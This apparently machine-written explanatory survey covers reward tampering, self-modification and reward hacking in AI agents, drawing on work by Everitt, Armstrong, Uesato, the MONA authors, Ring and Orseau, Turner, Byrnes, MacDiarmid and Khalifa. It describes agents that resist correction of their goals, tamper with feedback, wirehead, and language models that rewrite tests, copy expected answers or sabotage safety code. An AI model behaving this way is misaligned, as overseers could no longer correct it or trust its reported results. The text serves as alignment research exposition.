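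A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then, so it enters the command. With a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantees it a value of $1/(1-0.9)=10$, the highest possible. From then on it has no reason to play well, and in the worst case it will only try to stop anyone from changing its utility function back. An ignorant agent, which corresponds to the change-ignoring planner, is indifferent to the command because its predictions leave out the command's effect on its later moves, so it might enter the command by accident. A realistic agent, which corresponds to the change-considering planner, predicts that it would play worse chess afterwards and doesn't enter the command.

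Everitt and colleagues (2016) prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function in every situation it actually reaches. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had shown that such an agent won't modify its goals if it makes only changes that strictly increase its expected score. The 2016 theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily, so it rules out harmful changes that look neutral.

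Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only in realistic agents, but they measure harm by the original utility function. If the designers got that function wrong, the same theorem describes an agent that resists correction. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and raise two related problems. Random exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove its own exploration. If its designers meant its utility function to change as it learned what people value, it may also modify itself to stop learning.

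### The price of accepting every change

The change-ignoring planner avoids these problems by leaving its goals unprotected. Everitt and Hutter note that it has no reason to stop hackers from replacing its reward function, or to make sure an upgrade doesn't corrupt it. It also has no reason to improve its own software, since it doesn't count the benefit to its later decisions. If it builds other agents to help with its task, correcting the original agent may leave the helpers pursuing the old goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses this last problem by defining recursively corrigible goals. An agent with such a goal accepts updates to it, and any agents the goal gives it a reason to create must also have recursively corrigible goals.

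The change-ignoring robot can also waste work. Even if the user has announced that the parameters will change after three steps, it spends those steps carrying in rocks, which it may later have to carry out again.

According to Everitt and Hutter, a change-ignoring agent won't resist being turned into a change-considering one, but a change-considering agent will resist the reverse. A single mistaken update could therefore make a correctable agent resist all later corrections.

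### Learning a reward function the agent cannot influence

The main alternative treats the right reward function as a fact the agent has to learn. If the ten-step robot thinks its designers are equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, working without asking earns 0 on average. If it guesses for three steps and then learns the answer when it passes the user, it can expect 0 + 7 = 7. A one-step detour to ask at the start is worth 9, so this robot, unlike either of the earlier planners, takes a detour to be corrected.

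This works only if the robot can't influence the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The paper models the child as an agent moving on a board. The "banker" reward function gives 10 for collecting money, the "doctor" reward function gives 1 for collecting a stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for each move. Until the agent asks, it scores outcomes by the average of the two reward functions.

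The agents used Q-learning, an off-policy method. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned to avoid the update by not asking. Without an answer, the money counted as 5, so going straight to it had a value of 4.9, although it scored −0.1 by the correct reward function. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent learned to seek out the convenient update. It walked to the mother and back before taking the money, even though her answer was always the same, and earned 9.5 instead of the 9.9 for going directly.

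Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the average reward function it expects to learn. An agent can still manipulate a process that isn't riggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the average is unchanged, but the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

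They therefore define a stricter property. A process is uninfluenceable if everything the agent learns about the reward function $R$ comes from learning which environment $\mu$ it is in:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the complete history. The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about $\mu$, but not which reward function belongs to each environment.

Designers can build such a process in two ways. In direct learning, the agent treats the user's statements as evidence about a fixed, hidden reward function. In the counterfactual approach, it pursues the reward function that would have resulted from following a harmless default policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximize whatever people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The agent can write its own note, but it learns nothing from doing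 so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained. In their board world, the default was to go and ask the mother. When both parents would say "doctor", the counterfactual agent went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

Both approaches can require a lot of computation, and both can lead an agent to ignore a valid correction. The direct learner never observes the intended reward, so its designers must specify in advance how the user's statements relate to that reward. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction as uninformative. A counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the default policy. An agent that values information about its goal might also get that information by unacceptable means, such as interrogating the user by force.

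Everitt and colleagues also point out that a designer could easily program a change-ignoring planner by mistake. If the agent estimates the reward function from the data so far and uses that estimate to score every plan, the scores leave out what the agent would learn while carrying out the plan.

Armstrong and colleagues caution that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, so designers would have to settle a great deal beforehand. Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that learns its reward function by an uninfluenceable process but ignores possible future changes to that process. The agent can prepare for corrections it expects, and it has no reason to stop the user from replacing a learning process that goes wrong.

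## Feedback on the action taken or on a separately drawn action

Most deep reinforcement learning systems learn from feedback that arrives after they have acted, so they can't judge a change to their reward function before making it, as a planner can. In the Alignment Newsletter, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of a personal assistant that occasionally asks its user how satisfied they are, writes the answer to a file and trains on the file. If the assistant overwrites the file with top marks, those marks become its score for doing so.

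Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) break this link with decoupled feedback in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. The agent executes one action and asks its supervisor about another, drawn independently. The supervisor's answer changes only the probability of the action the agent asked about. They call their version decoupled approval.

### A decision process with corrupted feedback

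The analysis needs a formalism in which actions can affect feedback. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, provide one, the corrupt-feedback Markov decision process. In state $s$ the agent executes an action $a$, which leads to state $s'$, and sends the supervisor a query $k$. The supervisor's true answer is $\delta(s,k)$, but the agent observes only

$$\tilde d=c(s',\,k,\,\delta(s,k))$$

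where $c$ is the corruption function. In ordinary training the query is always the executed action, so $k=a$.

No method can learn under every corruption function, because if $c$ replaces every answer with the same number, the answers contain no information. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that corruption adds the same amount to every answer, so that $\tilde d=\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}$. The amount can depend on where the executed action led, but not on the query. A button that raises all scores by 10 fits this assumption.

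The supervisor's answers express approval, meaning how good an action is given its long-term consequences. Since approval already accounts for those consequences, the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step. Designers can use a standard algorithm with the discount factor $\gamma$ set to 0, which makes the training myopic.

This arrangement doesn't fit the on-policy or the off-policy label well. The data is as fresh as in any on-policy method, but the agent gets no feedback on the action it executed, and ordinary off-policy learning does provide that feedback.

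### Honesty at 1, tampering at 10

Suppose the supervisor approves of an honest action at 1 and of a tampering action at 0, and that tampering adds 10 to all feedback. The agent can observe four scores:

| Executed action | Score if the query is the honest action | Score if the query is the tampering action |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |

Coupled training reinforces tampering because the tampering action scores 10 and the honest action scores 1. With decoupled feedback, the honest query scores 1 point higher than the tampering query, whichever action the agent executes.

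A single update can still make tampering more likely, as when the agent tampers and also asks about tampering, which gets a score of 10. If a policy chooses each action half the time, a score of $x$ raises the log-odds of honesty by $x/2$ when the query is honest and lowers them by $x/2$ when it is not. The four combinations of action and query are equally likely and change the log-odds by 0.5, 0, 5.5 and −5. The average is +0.25, the same as without corruption. In coupled training, the changes are 0.5 and −5, for an average of −2.25.

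The general proof takes two lines. The expected policy-gradient update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\right]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\right]$$

and the last factor is zero, because

$$\sum_k\pi(k\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)=\nabla\sum_k\pi(k\mid s)=\nabla 1=0.$$

The corruption term splits into a product because $c_{s'}$ depends on the executed action, which is independent of the query. When $k=a$, it does not split, and the corruption stays in the update. With decoupling, the corruption therefore acts like a baseline, except that it makes the estimate noisier.

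Shah points out that the proof only requires the supervisor to avoid rewarding tampering, not to recognize it. If the user is asked whether the assistant should overwrite the satisfaction file, they need to see that this wouldn't help with anything, but they don't need to realize that it would corrupt the training data.

### Why the Q-learning version needs a correction

The Q-learning version keeps a running average of the observed approval for each query in each state. Its update has no $\max$ term because, with the discount at 0, it doesn't evaluate a next action. At any moment the honest query still has the higher expected score, but the running average combines scores from different moments, and the policy changes between them.

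Suppose the policy tampers 90% of the time during one half of training and 10% of the time during the other. While it mostly tampers, the corruption averages 9, so honest queries average 10 and tampering queries 9. While it is mostly honest, they average 2 and 1. Honesty is ahead by 1 in both halves. But the agent draws its queries from the same policy, so nine-tenths of its queries about tampering fall in the half when scores are high. Over the whole of training, tampering queries average

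$$0.9\times 9+0.1\times 1=8.2$$

and honest ones

$$0.1\times 10+0.9\times 2=2.8.$$

Uesato and colleagues found this in a two-state world with the same numbers as the example above. The estimate for honesty rose slowly until it overtook the one for tampering. The agent then switched to honest actions, the corruption stopped, and the estimate for honesty collapsed. The executed action never influenced which query the agent sent, but the changing policy influenced both the action and the query, which statisticians call confounding.

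The correction divides the learning rate by the probability of the query, so a rare query changes its estimate more. In the example, both halves of training then count equally, and honesty averages 6 and tampering averages 5. In 98 of 100 runs from random starting values, the corrected method favoured honesty more than 80% of the time. This happened in 15 runs without the correction and in none with coupled feedback.

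The policy gradient needs no such correction because $\nabla\log\pi$ equals $\nabla\pi/\pi$, which already divides by the action's probability. This reverses the usual roles, since here Q-learning has to correct for how often its own policy chose each action.

### Apples, doors and movable scores

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a 3D environment where the agent sees from an avatar's viewpoint. In the main task, small apples that each give a reward of 1 are scattered around a large room. A large apple that gives a reward of 10 is behind a door that opens when the avatar stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first.

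The feedback is stored in the room as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving one block corrupts the next piece of feedback, and moving the other corrupts all the feedback that follows. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

The approval came from a network that had learned action values in a version of the task with uncorrupted rewards. Nothing in its training had penalized tampering. Most results are averages over two training runs, each tested on 5,000 episodes:

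| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
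| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference agent trained on uncorrupted rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The decoupled policy gradient matched the reference agent's 6%. That is roughly the rate of accidental knocks, since the reference agent had no incentive to move the blocks.

The difference between 78% and 84% probably means little, since standard training varied by 20% across three runs, but the penalty clearly failed. It relied on a neural network trained to recognize tampering, which ended the episode when it was more than 50% confident. The detector missed no tampering by a separate standard agent. But the agent trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner agent had similarly found the corner that the Blocker missed.

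### How much comes from short-sightedness

Coupled approval accounted for most of the reduction in tampering, cutting the rate from 78% to 26% with Q-learning and to 18% with policy gradients. Decoupling lowered these rates by another 14 and 12 percentage points, respectively. The approval agents also received better feedback than the standard agent, because it came from a network that could already do the task, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of short-sightedness.

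The behaviour of the coupled agents suggests why short-sightedness helps. They gathered apples as intended until they came across a block, then threw it for an immediate high score and went back to the apples. A myopic agent has no reason to walk across the room to reach a block, but it will throw one that it comes across.

Decoupling should therefore matter most when opportunities to tamper are nearby, and the other experiments support this. Uesato and colleagues generated 1,000 small random worlds in which any step could cause a large corruption. The decoupled policy gradient reached at least 80% of the approver's return in all of them, while the coupled one did so in only 35%. In a second 3D task, by contrast, every approval agent tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, whether or not its feedback was decoupled. The approver in that task had learned to avoid tampering, so short-sighted training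 on its answers was enough to keep tampering rare.

In practice, supervisors would probably judge larger actions, such as "reorganize my files", rather than single movements. That makes approval easier to give, but one approved instruction could then include a whole sequence of tampering steps, and the agent's short-sightedness would not prevent them because they all fall within a single action.

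### Corruption that favours its own query

The proof fails if tampering raises the score of tampering in particular. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. For instance, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is a valuable service, and the user's later answers would then favour persuasion over everything else.

In a variant of the example, tampering adds 10 only to answers about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, a query about tampering scores $10p$ on average and an honest query always scores 1. The decoupled update therefore favours honesty when $p$ is below 10% and tampering when $p$ is above 10%, whereas coupled training favours tampering from the start. So decoupling still helps if the initial policy rarely tampers. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee of this kind could replace their strict assumption, but they don't prove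 one.

### What the supervisor has to know

With decoupled feedback, the supervisor rates an action the agent never took, and so has to imagine its results rather than observe them, as they could for an executed action. This is hard for a motor command and laborious at the scale of these experiments, which ran for about 100 million steps.

The theory also assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate, so that choosing the most approved action at every step gives the best long-term result. Accurate approval depends on what the agent will do next. The approver in the experiments made Q-learning's assumption and valued each action as if ideal behaviour would follow. Uesato and colleagues note that approval should ideally reflect the agent's current policy, which is Sarsa's assumption. An approver that assumes ideal behaviour would recommend the path along the cliff edge to an agent that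 still sometimes takes a wrong step.

Shah also objects that the experiments reset the room after every episode, whereas in many real settings corrupted feedback would stay corrupted. Decoupling keeps training from reinforcing a tampering action that the agent tries by chance, but if the action rewrites the source code of the reward function, a single try may corrupt the feedback permanently. Shah expects the method to help more with systems that reason about their options, since with decoupling they might never try such an action.

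### Myopic approval for language models

Training on human ratings of single chatbot responses is already short-sighted, since each response ends the episode. The question of how far ahead to optimize comes up when a model acts over many steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply approval to this case. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step it trains the model to maximize

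$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Rewards from later steps don't affect the update for this one.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps together earn a high reward that no single step would earn alone. In one test, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which was scored by how many of those tests it passed. Another model scored the test cases for correctness but was not asked whether they covered the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all expect the same output, and then code that did little more than pass them. With MONA, the model earned less observed reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.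 The researchers had told the model in a prompt that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have solved the problems too well for training to make a difference.

In a second test, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model described the same finances more sceptically for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and its decisions followed the tone of the summaries. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality and were about as accurate as they could be without it.

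Both methods received identical scores for each step, so step-by-step feedback alone did not prevent the hacking. Developers often use the term "process supervision" for methods that score individual steps but still train on the sum of those scores, which leaves the incentive to hack in place.

It is less clear why MONA avoided the trivial tests. In the podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) pointed out to Lindner, one of MONA's developers, that if the scoring model rewards only correctness, easy tests score as well as hard ones, and nothing in myopic training discourages them. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably also gave thorough tests slightly higher scores, and that the team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. So the result may depend on an overseer who finds the hack slightly odd, even without understanding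 it.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

MONA loses its protection if the overseer's approval depends on the actual results. An overseer who tries every action in the real environment and approves of whatever earned a high reward has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning. Basing approval on a prediction market would be a subtler mistake in the loan task, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it worked.

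Filan describes the danger as a middle range of knowledge, where the overseer foresees the high reward but doesn't see how the hack works. An overseer who can't foresee the reward won't approve of the preparations for it, and one who understands the hack will reject them. Lindner agrees that the middle case could happen, but thinks it less likely than either of the other two.

MONA also limits what a system can learn to do. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. They recommended against using the method on the systems of early 2025, in which developers could still detect and correct reward hacking. Later in 2025, Lindner said the team had hoped for a realistic demonstration but hadn't achieved one.

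The clearest follow-up uses MONA's third test, a small board game. The agent should push one box into a hole, at which point a camera ends the episode, but it can block the camera with a box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that agents blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary training and in none under MONA. In the original test, MONA's approval came from a policy that already played as intended. Heath replaced that policy with classifiers trained to predict intended and hacking behaviour. The best version never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with the original approval. It had trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original. Because the agent rarely completed the task, it had little chance to hack it, so the result is weak evidence about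 whether learned approval is safe.

*MONA* is now commonly listed as a remedy, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes it among the ways to address deception in language-model agents. The evidence for it still comes mostly from these small tests.

### Has anyone decoupled a language model's feedback?

Like decoupled approval, MONA optimizes short-sightedly, but its overseer scores the action the model took rather than a separately drawn one, so the model still has an incentive to influence that score. Farquhar and colleagues prove with a causal diagram that MONA removes the incentive to control later states and rewards, but not the incentive to control the current approval. MONA therefore does not address a model that flatters its rater within a single response.

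Farquhar and colleagues' closest experiment to decoupling used a frozen copy of a model in the loan task. The model in training wrote the summary, the frozen one made the decision, and the result of that decision served as approval for the summary. The hacking came back because the model learned to convey nationality through a tone that the frozen model picked up. They call this approach conceptually related to decoupled approval, but it lacks the independent draw, since the summary that was scored also influenced the decision. The failure is therefore evidence about approval based on outcomes, not about decoupling.

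Nobody appears to have published a test in which a language model executes one action and learns from feedback on a second, independently drawn action. Drawing the second action would be easy, since a model can produce two continuations of the same text. For a coding agent, the trainer could run one proposed command and ask the rater about the other. If the executed command altered the grading script so that every score went up, the proof above would apply.

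It would not apply to a chatbot that persuades its rater. The rater has to read a response to judge it, so a persuasive response affects its own score even if nobody sends it to a user. When the action is text written to a human or AI judge, asking the judge about it is nearly the same as taking it.

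## Wireheading: what a learner must have tried

Decoupled feedback deals with tampering that an agent has already tried, but an agent that can predict the effects of its actions may not need to try tampering first. If its only aim is its reward signal, it wireheads in the narrow sense once it is confident enough that it can control that signal.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) analyses this case with a variant of AIXI, an idealized agent devised by Marcus Hutter. The agent, which no computer could run, considers every computable environment that fits its history, weights each by a prior probability, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

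Ring and Orseau give the agent a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets it change its inputs before they reach it. Each of its actions has two parts, a move in the ordinary environment and a program $d_t$ for the box. If the environment produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first the program leaves everything unchanged. But the reward, a number between 0 and 1, is part of the observation, so the agent can write a program that always returns a reward of 1.

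Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box being real, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box is real but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. It therefore uses the box at the latest when

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work switches by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box, while one that expects 0.9 might wait until it is 91% sure.

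Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a goal defined on its observations would also use the box, and so would one rewarded for predicting its inputs, since it could feed itself a predictable sequence. A knowledge-seeking agent would not, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. They also consider environments that can overwrite the agent's code. A reward maximizer whose code is intact can always give itself full reward, so in a simplified version of this setting it acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

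Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* responds by defining utility on the agent's model of the world instead of on its inputs. The agent then gains nothing by faking an input, because it knows the world hasn't changed. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an inaccurate one leads to simpler disasters than wireheading, such as someone shooting himself because he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

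In a footnote to their delusion-box argument, Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its environment and that $P$ has risen as high as the proof needs. This assumption is the argument's weak point for a learner, because they don't say how a real system would get that far.

### What a policy gradient can reinforce

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that most trained systems won't wirehead. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to that behaviour, and those were about rubbish and bins. If the robot later finds out what the button does, its training has given it no reason to press the button itself.

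The policy gradient makes part of this argument precise. If a policy stores the log-odds $z$ of taking an action $a$, the expected push on $z$ is the action's probability times its advantage:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z}=\pi(a)\,A(a)$$

If the robot presses its own button with probability one in a million and the advantage of doing so is 100, the push is 0.0001. If it bins rubbish with probability 0.5 and the advantage is 0.5, the push is 0.25, which is 2,500 times as strong. An action with probability zero gets no push, however much reward it would earn.

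The average is a little misleading, though, because nearly all updates contain no press, and the rare one that does is large. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single press adds about 10 to the log-odds, which raises the probability from one in a million to about 2%. The robot will then probably press again within the next hundred tries. So the outcome depends mostly on whether the first press happens, and the chance of that is 1% over 10,000 tries and 95% over three million.

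GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group, so a lone press among 16 responses gets an advantage of about 3.9, even if its reward is enormous. The first press then changes the policy far less than it would without this division.

Turner accepts that pressing the button early would make the system more likely to press it again, and recommends keeping the button away from the system until it can model the effects of pressing it. By then, according to the essay, a robot that cares about clearing rubbish would see that wireheading would stop it caring about rubbish, and would leave the button alone. This prediction goes well beyond the formula, which describes how the policy's probabilities change, not what the robot cares about.

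Some theorems guarantee that a learner converges to the policy with the most reward, but Turner argues that they require the learner to try everything. If a drug on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding, an algorithm that met the theorems' conditions would eventually send the agent there to take it. Real systems don't explore that thoroughly, and one that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

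Another objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce systems that seek reward. The essay replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward during training, such as a full bin. This holds only until the policy samples a way to get reward with the bin empty, which training then favours too. In Uesato and colleagues' REALab experiments, for example, the blocks that stored the feedback were within the agent's reach, and standard training usually led to tampering. The essay's argument therefore gives a reason to expect tampering where the policy can easily stumble on it, but to doubt it where it takes a long and unlikely sequence of steps.

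### Learning from somebody else's tampering

A Q-learner can learn to press the button from another agent's experience. Suppose its stored data includes one episode in which another agent pressed the button, earned 100 and stopped. The learner's estimate for pressing starts at 0, and each replay of that episode moves it a tenth of the way to 100. After two replays the estimate is 19, already higher than the 10 that honest work is worth, and after 50 it is 99.5. The maximum in the update then passes this value back to the recorded steps that led to the button. The learner can learn the whole route from one recording, even if its own policy has never come near the button.

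A policy gradient can also use the recording, but the importance ratio limits its effect. If the other agent always pressed the button, the ratio is one in a million, and multiplying it by the advantage of 100 gives 0.0001 again. A correctly weighted recording therefore changes the policy no more, on average, than the policy's own samples would.

Supervised fine-tuning has no such weight. It raises the log probability of the recorded action, and the gradient with respect to $z$ is $1-\pi(a)$, which is almost 1 for a rare action. So the update is largest for actions the model would almost never take. If 1% of the demonstrations in a given situation show a button press, imitation raises the probability of pressing to about 1% and then stops, because the model now matches its data. On-policy training could then continue from there, since about one in a hundred samples would include a press.

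### Planners that have never pressed the button

Ring and Orseau's agent plans, so it can choose the delusion box based on a prediction alone. Turner's essay calls AIXI irrelevant to alignment in practice, and a later note restricts the essay to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the world. Seth Herd, answering the LessWrong question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, objects that this restriction leaves out people and the AI systems most worth worrying about. Herd expects capable agents to pursue maximum reward even more than people do, unless their designers take great care to prevent it.

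Steven Byrnes, who studies how future AI might learn the way the brain does, also expects such systems to be planners, but doubts that they will generally aim at reward. The planner in Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* can't run its reward function on hypothetical events, so it scores each plan with a value function learned from past rewards. If the planner has never pressed the button, its value function hasn't been trained on the result, so understanding that a press would bring reward doesn't by itself raise the plan's score.

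Byrnes gives a reason this may remain true even after the planner understands its own workings. A child learns that eating sweets feels good, and learns to predict that reward accurately. Later the child learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward. But the child already expects the reward, so there is no prediction error to update the value of those signals. Byrnes thinks a planner might still acquire a weak drive to wirehead, wanting more reward if other things are equal, but he thinks a drive that overrides every other concern is less likely.

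A few presses of a reward button could be enough to make a learner seek more. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes compares the presses to doses of an addictive drug, since people become addicted by taking a drug, not by hearing about it. A planner would need only a little experience of the button before it made elaborate plans to have it pressed again, just as a person who has had one good meal at a restaurant can book another table and work out which bus to take. Those plans might include taking control of the button. The planner may want the press itself, because that is the visible event just before the reward. Byrnes suggests that if people instead paused the system after it sent an email and entered a score where it couldn't see, it would come to like sending good emails.

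Herd is right that Turner's argument about sampling doesn't cover planners, but planning alone doesn't make a system seek reward. A planner that scores plans by learned values probably needs some experience of tampering before it seeks reward, though much less than a policy-gradient learner would.

However, Byrnes also argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that every further update fits the value function more closely to the reward function, including its mistakes, and so pushes the system towards exploiting them. Wireheading is a special case of this exploitation. Learned values can resist this pressure, as when people refuse a drug because they don't want to become addicted. Byrnes notes in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that some people even take naltrexone, which in effect edits their own reward function. An AI system might edit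 its reward function to protect aims its designers never wanted, and later updates would come too late to prevent the edit. A policy that supplies its own training data can also limit what training can change, which is known as exploration hacking. Jang and colleagues studied this in language models in April 2026.

### Language models have read about hacks

Turner's essay leaves open how pretraining would change its conclusions. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes offers the answer that pretraining turns observation directly into behaviour, because it teaches a model to produce the text it has observed. Byrnes illustrates this with made-up probabilities that a model correctly answers a hard proof question. A randomly initialized network might succeed with probability $10^{-50}$, which is too low for sampling to be of use. Pretraining might raise that to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback to 1%,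 and reinforcement learning on checkable answers to 30%.

The same should hold for cheating. Reading about a button would not be enough to make Byrnes's planner pursue it, but training a language model on text about a trick for passing tests makes the model somewhat more likely to write that trick. Once the trick appears in the model's samples, a policy gradient can reinforce it.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used this route deliberately in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model knowledge of specific reward hacks, either by training it on artificial documents about them or by describing them in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's training, chosen because the hacks worked on them. The model learned to use the hacks, and its misbehaviour spread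 beyond coding tests to cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety-related code.

This experiment shows that on-policy training can amplify a hack the model has only read about. It provides less evidence about how often that happens by accident, because the researchers picked documents and tasks that matched.

### A few bad demonstrations

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which nobody had planned the bad examples. Their models are given a set of numbers and must reach a target with ordinary arithmetic, using each number once. One file holds the problem and a blank for the answer, and another holds the test. The model can write to both, so it can fill in a correct expression, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. Training rewards the model for passing the test and for correct formatting. It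 is easy to compute whether the expression solves the original problem, but the researchers used that check only to measure hacking.

They first trained eight models with GRPO alone. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at arithmetic, even though the loophole was available throughout.

The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning with models they had first fine-tuned on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They collected about 16,000 solutions and, following common practice, kept the 15,599 that passed the test. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and the filter couldn't catch solutions that passed the test by cheating. About 1.2% of the remaining examples, or fewer than 200, were hacks.

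After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several had learned to exploit the test, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended up hacking more than 96% of the time. Correct solutions became rarer as hacking rose, so hacking was replacing arithmetic the models could already do.

A rough calculation shows why so few examples might be enough. Suppose each training step samples 16 responses to each of 32 problems, so a hundred steps produce 51,200 responses. If the model hacks once in a million responses, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of these is a hack. If it hacks as often as its teacher did, about 610 will be hacks. Each hack passes the test, so it has a large advantage on problems where the honest attempts fail.

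Other results from Khalifa and colleagues support the explanation that fine-tuning introduced the behaviour. When they removed the hacked examples and ran the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero. The model solved about 78% of problems correctly, more than with any other remedy they tried, including penalties for hacking and prompts that presented it as permitted.

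They also built fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples each for three smaller models, with hacks making up 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples. All three models hacked earlier when the set contained more hacks. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with every set. Qwen2.5-3B stopped at about 19% with the smallest share of hacks and at roughly half with the larger ones.

The two models also hacked in different ways, as one would expect if training amplifies whichever hack a model happens to sample. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the teacher's hacks, almost always removed the check from the test file. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had found its hack through reinforcement learning alone, left that file untouched and changed the target to match an expression it could compute. The models differ in size too, so this isn't a clean comparison.

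Seeding isn't always necessary or sufficient. Two models found a hack without any demonstrations, and Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero even after it saw them. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain its resistance, but they didn't test this.

### Effects on behaviour that was never sampled

Reinforcing one action in a neural network can change the probability of many others, including ones it never sampled, because the actions share parameters. The formula for a single action doesn't account for this effect.

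Khalifa and colleagues tested for this with HumanEval, ordinary programming problems that their reinforcement learning had not included. They showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. An AI monitor then looked for solutions that copied the expected answers instead of computing them. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that did this rose from 4% in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41% after all the training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 3% to 38%. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% only after reinforcement learning.

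The monitor's judgements agreed only moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the increases are large. The hacks had also changed. Rewriting a test file in one environment had made the models more likely to copy test answers in another. This is a serious problem for any argument that a system won't tamper in a particular way because it has never sampled doing so, since having sampled something related may be enough.

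### Passing a flawed test or pursuing reward

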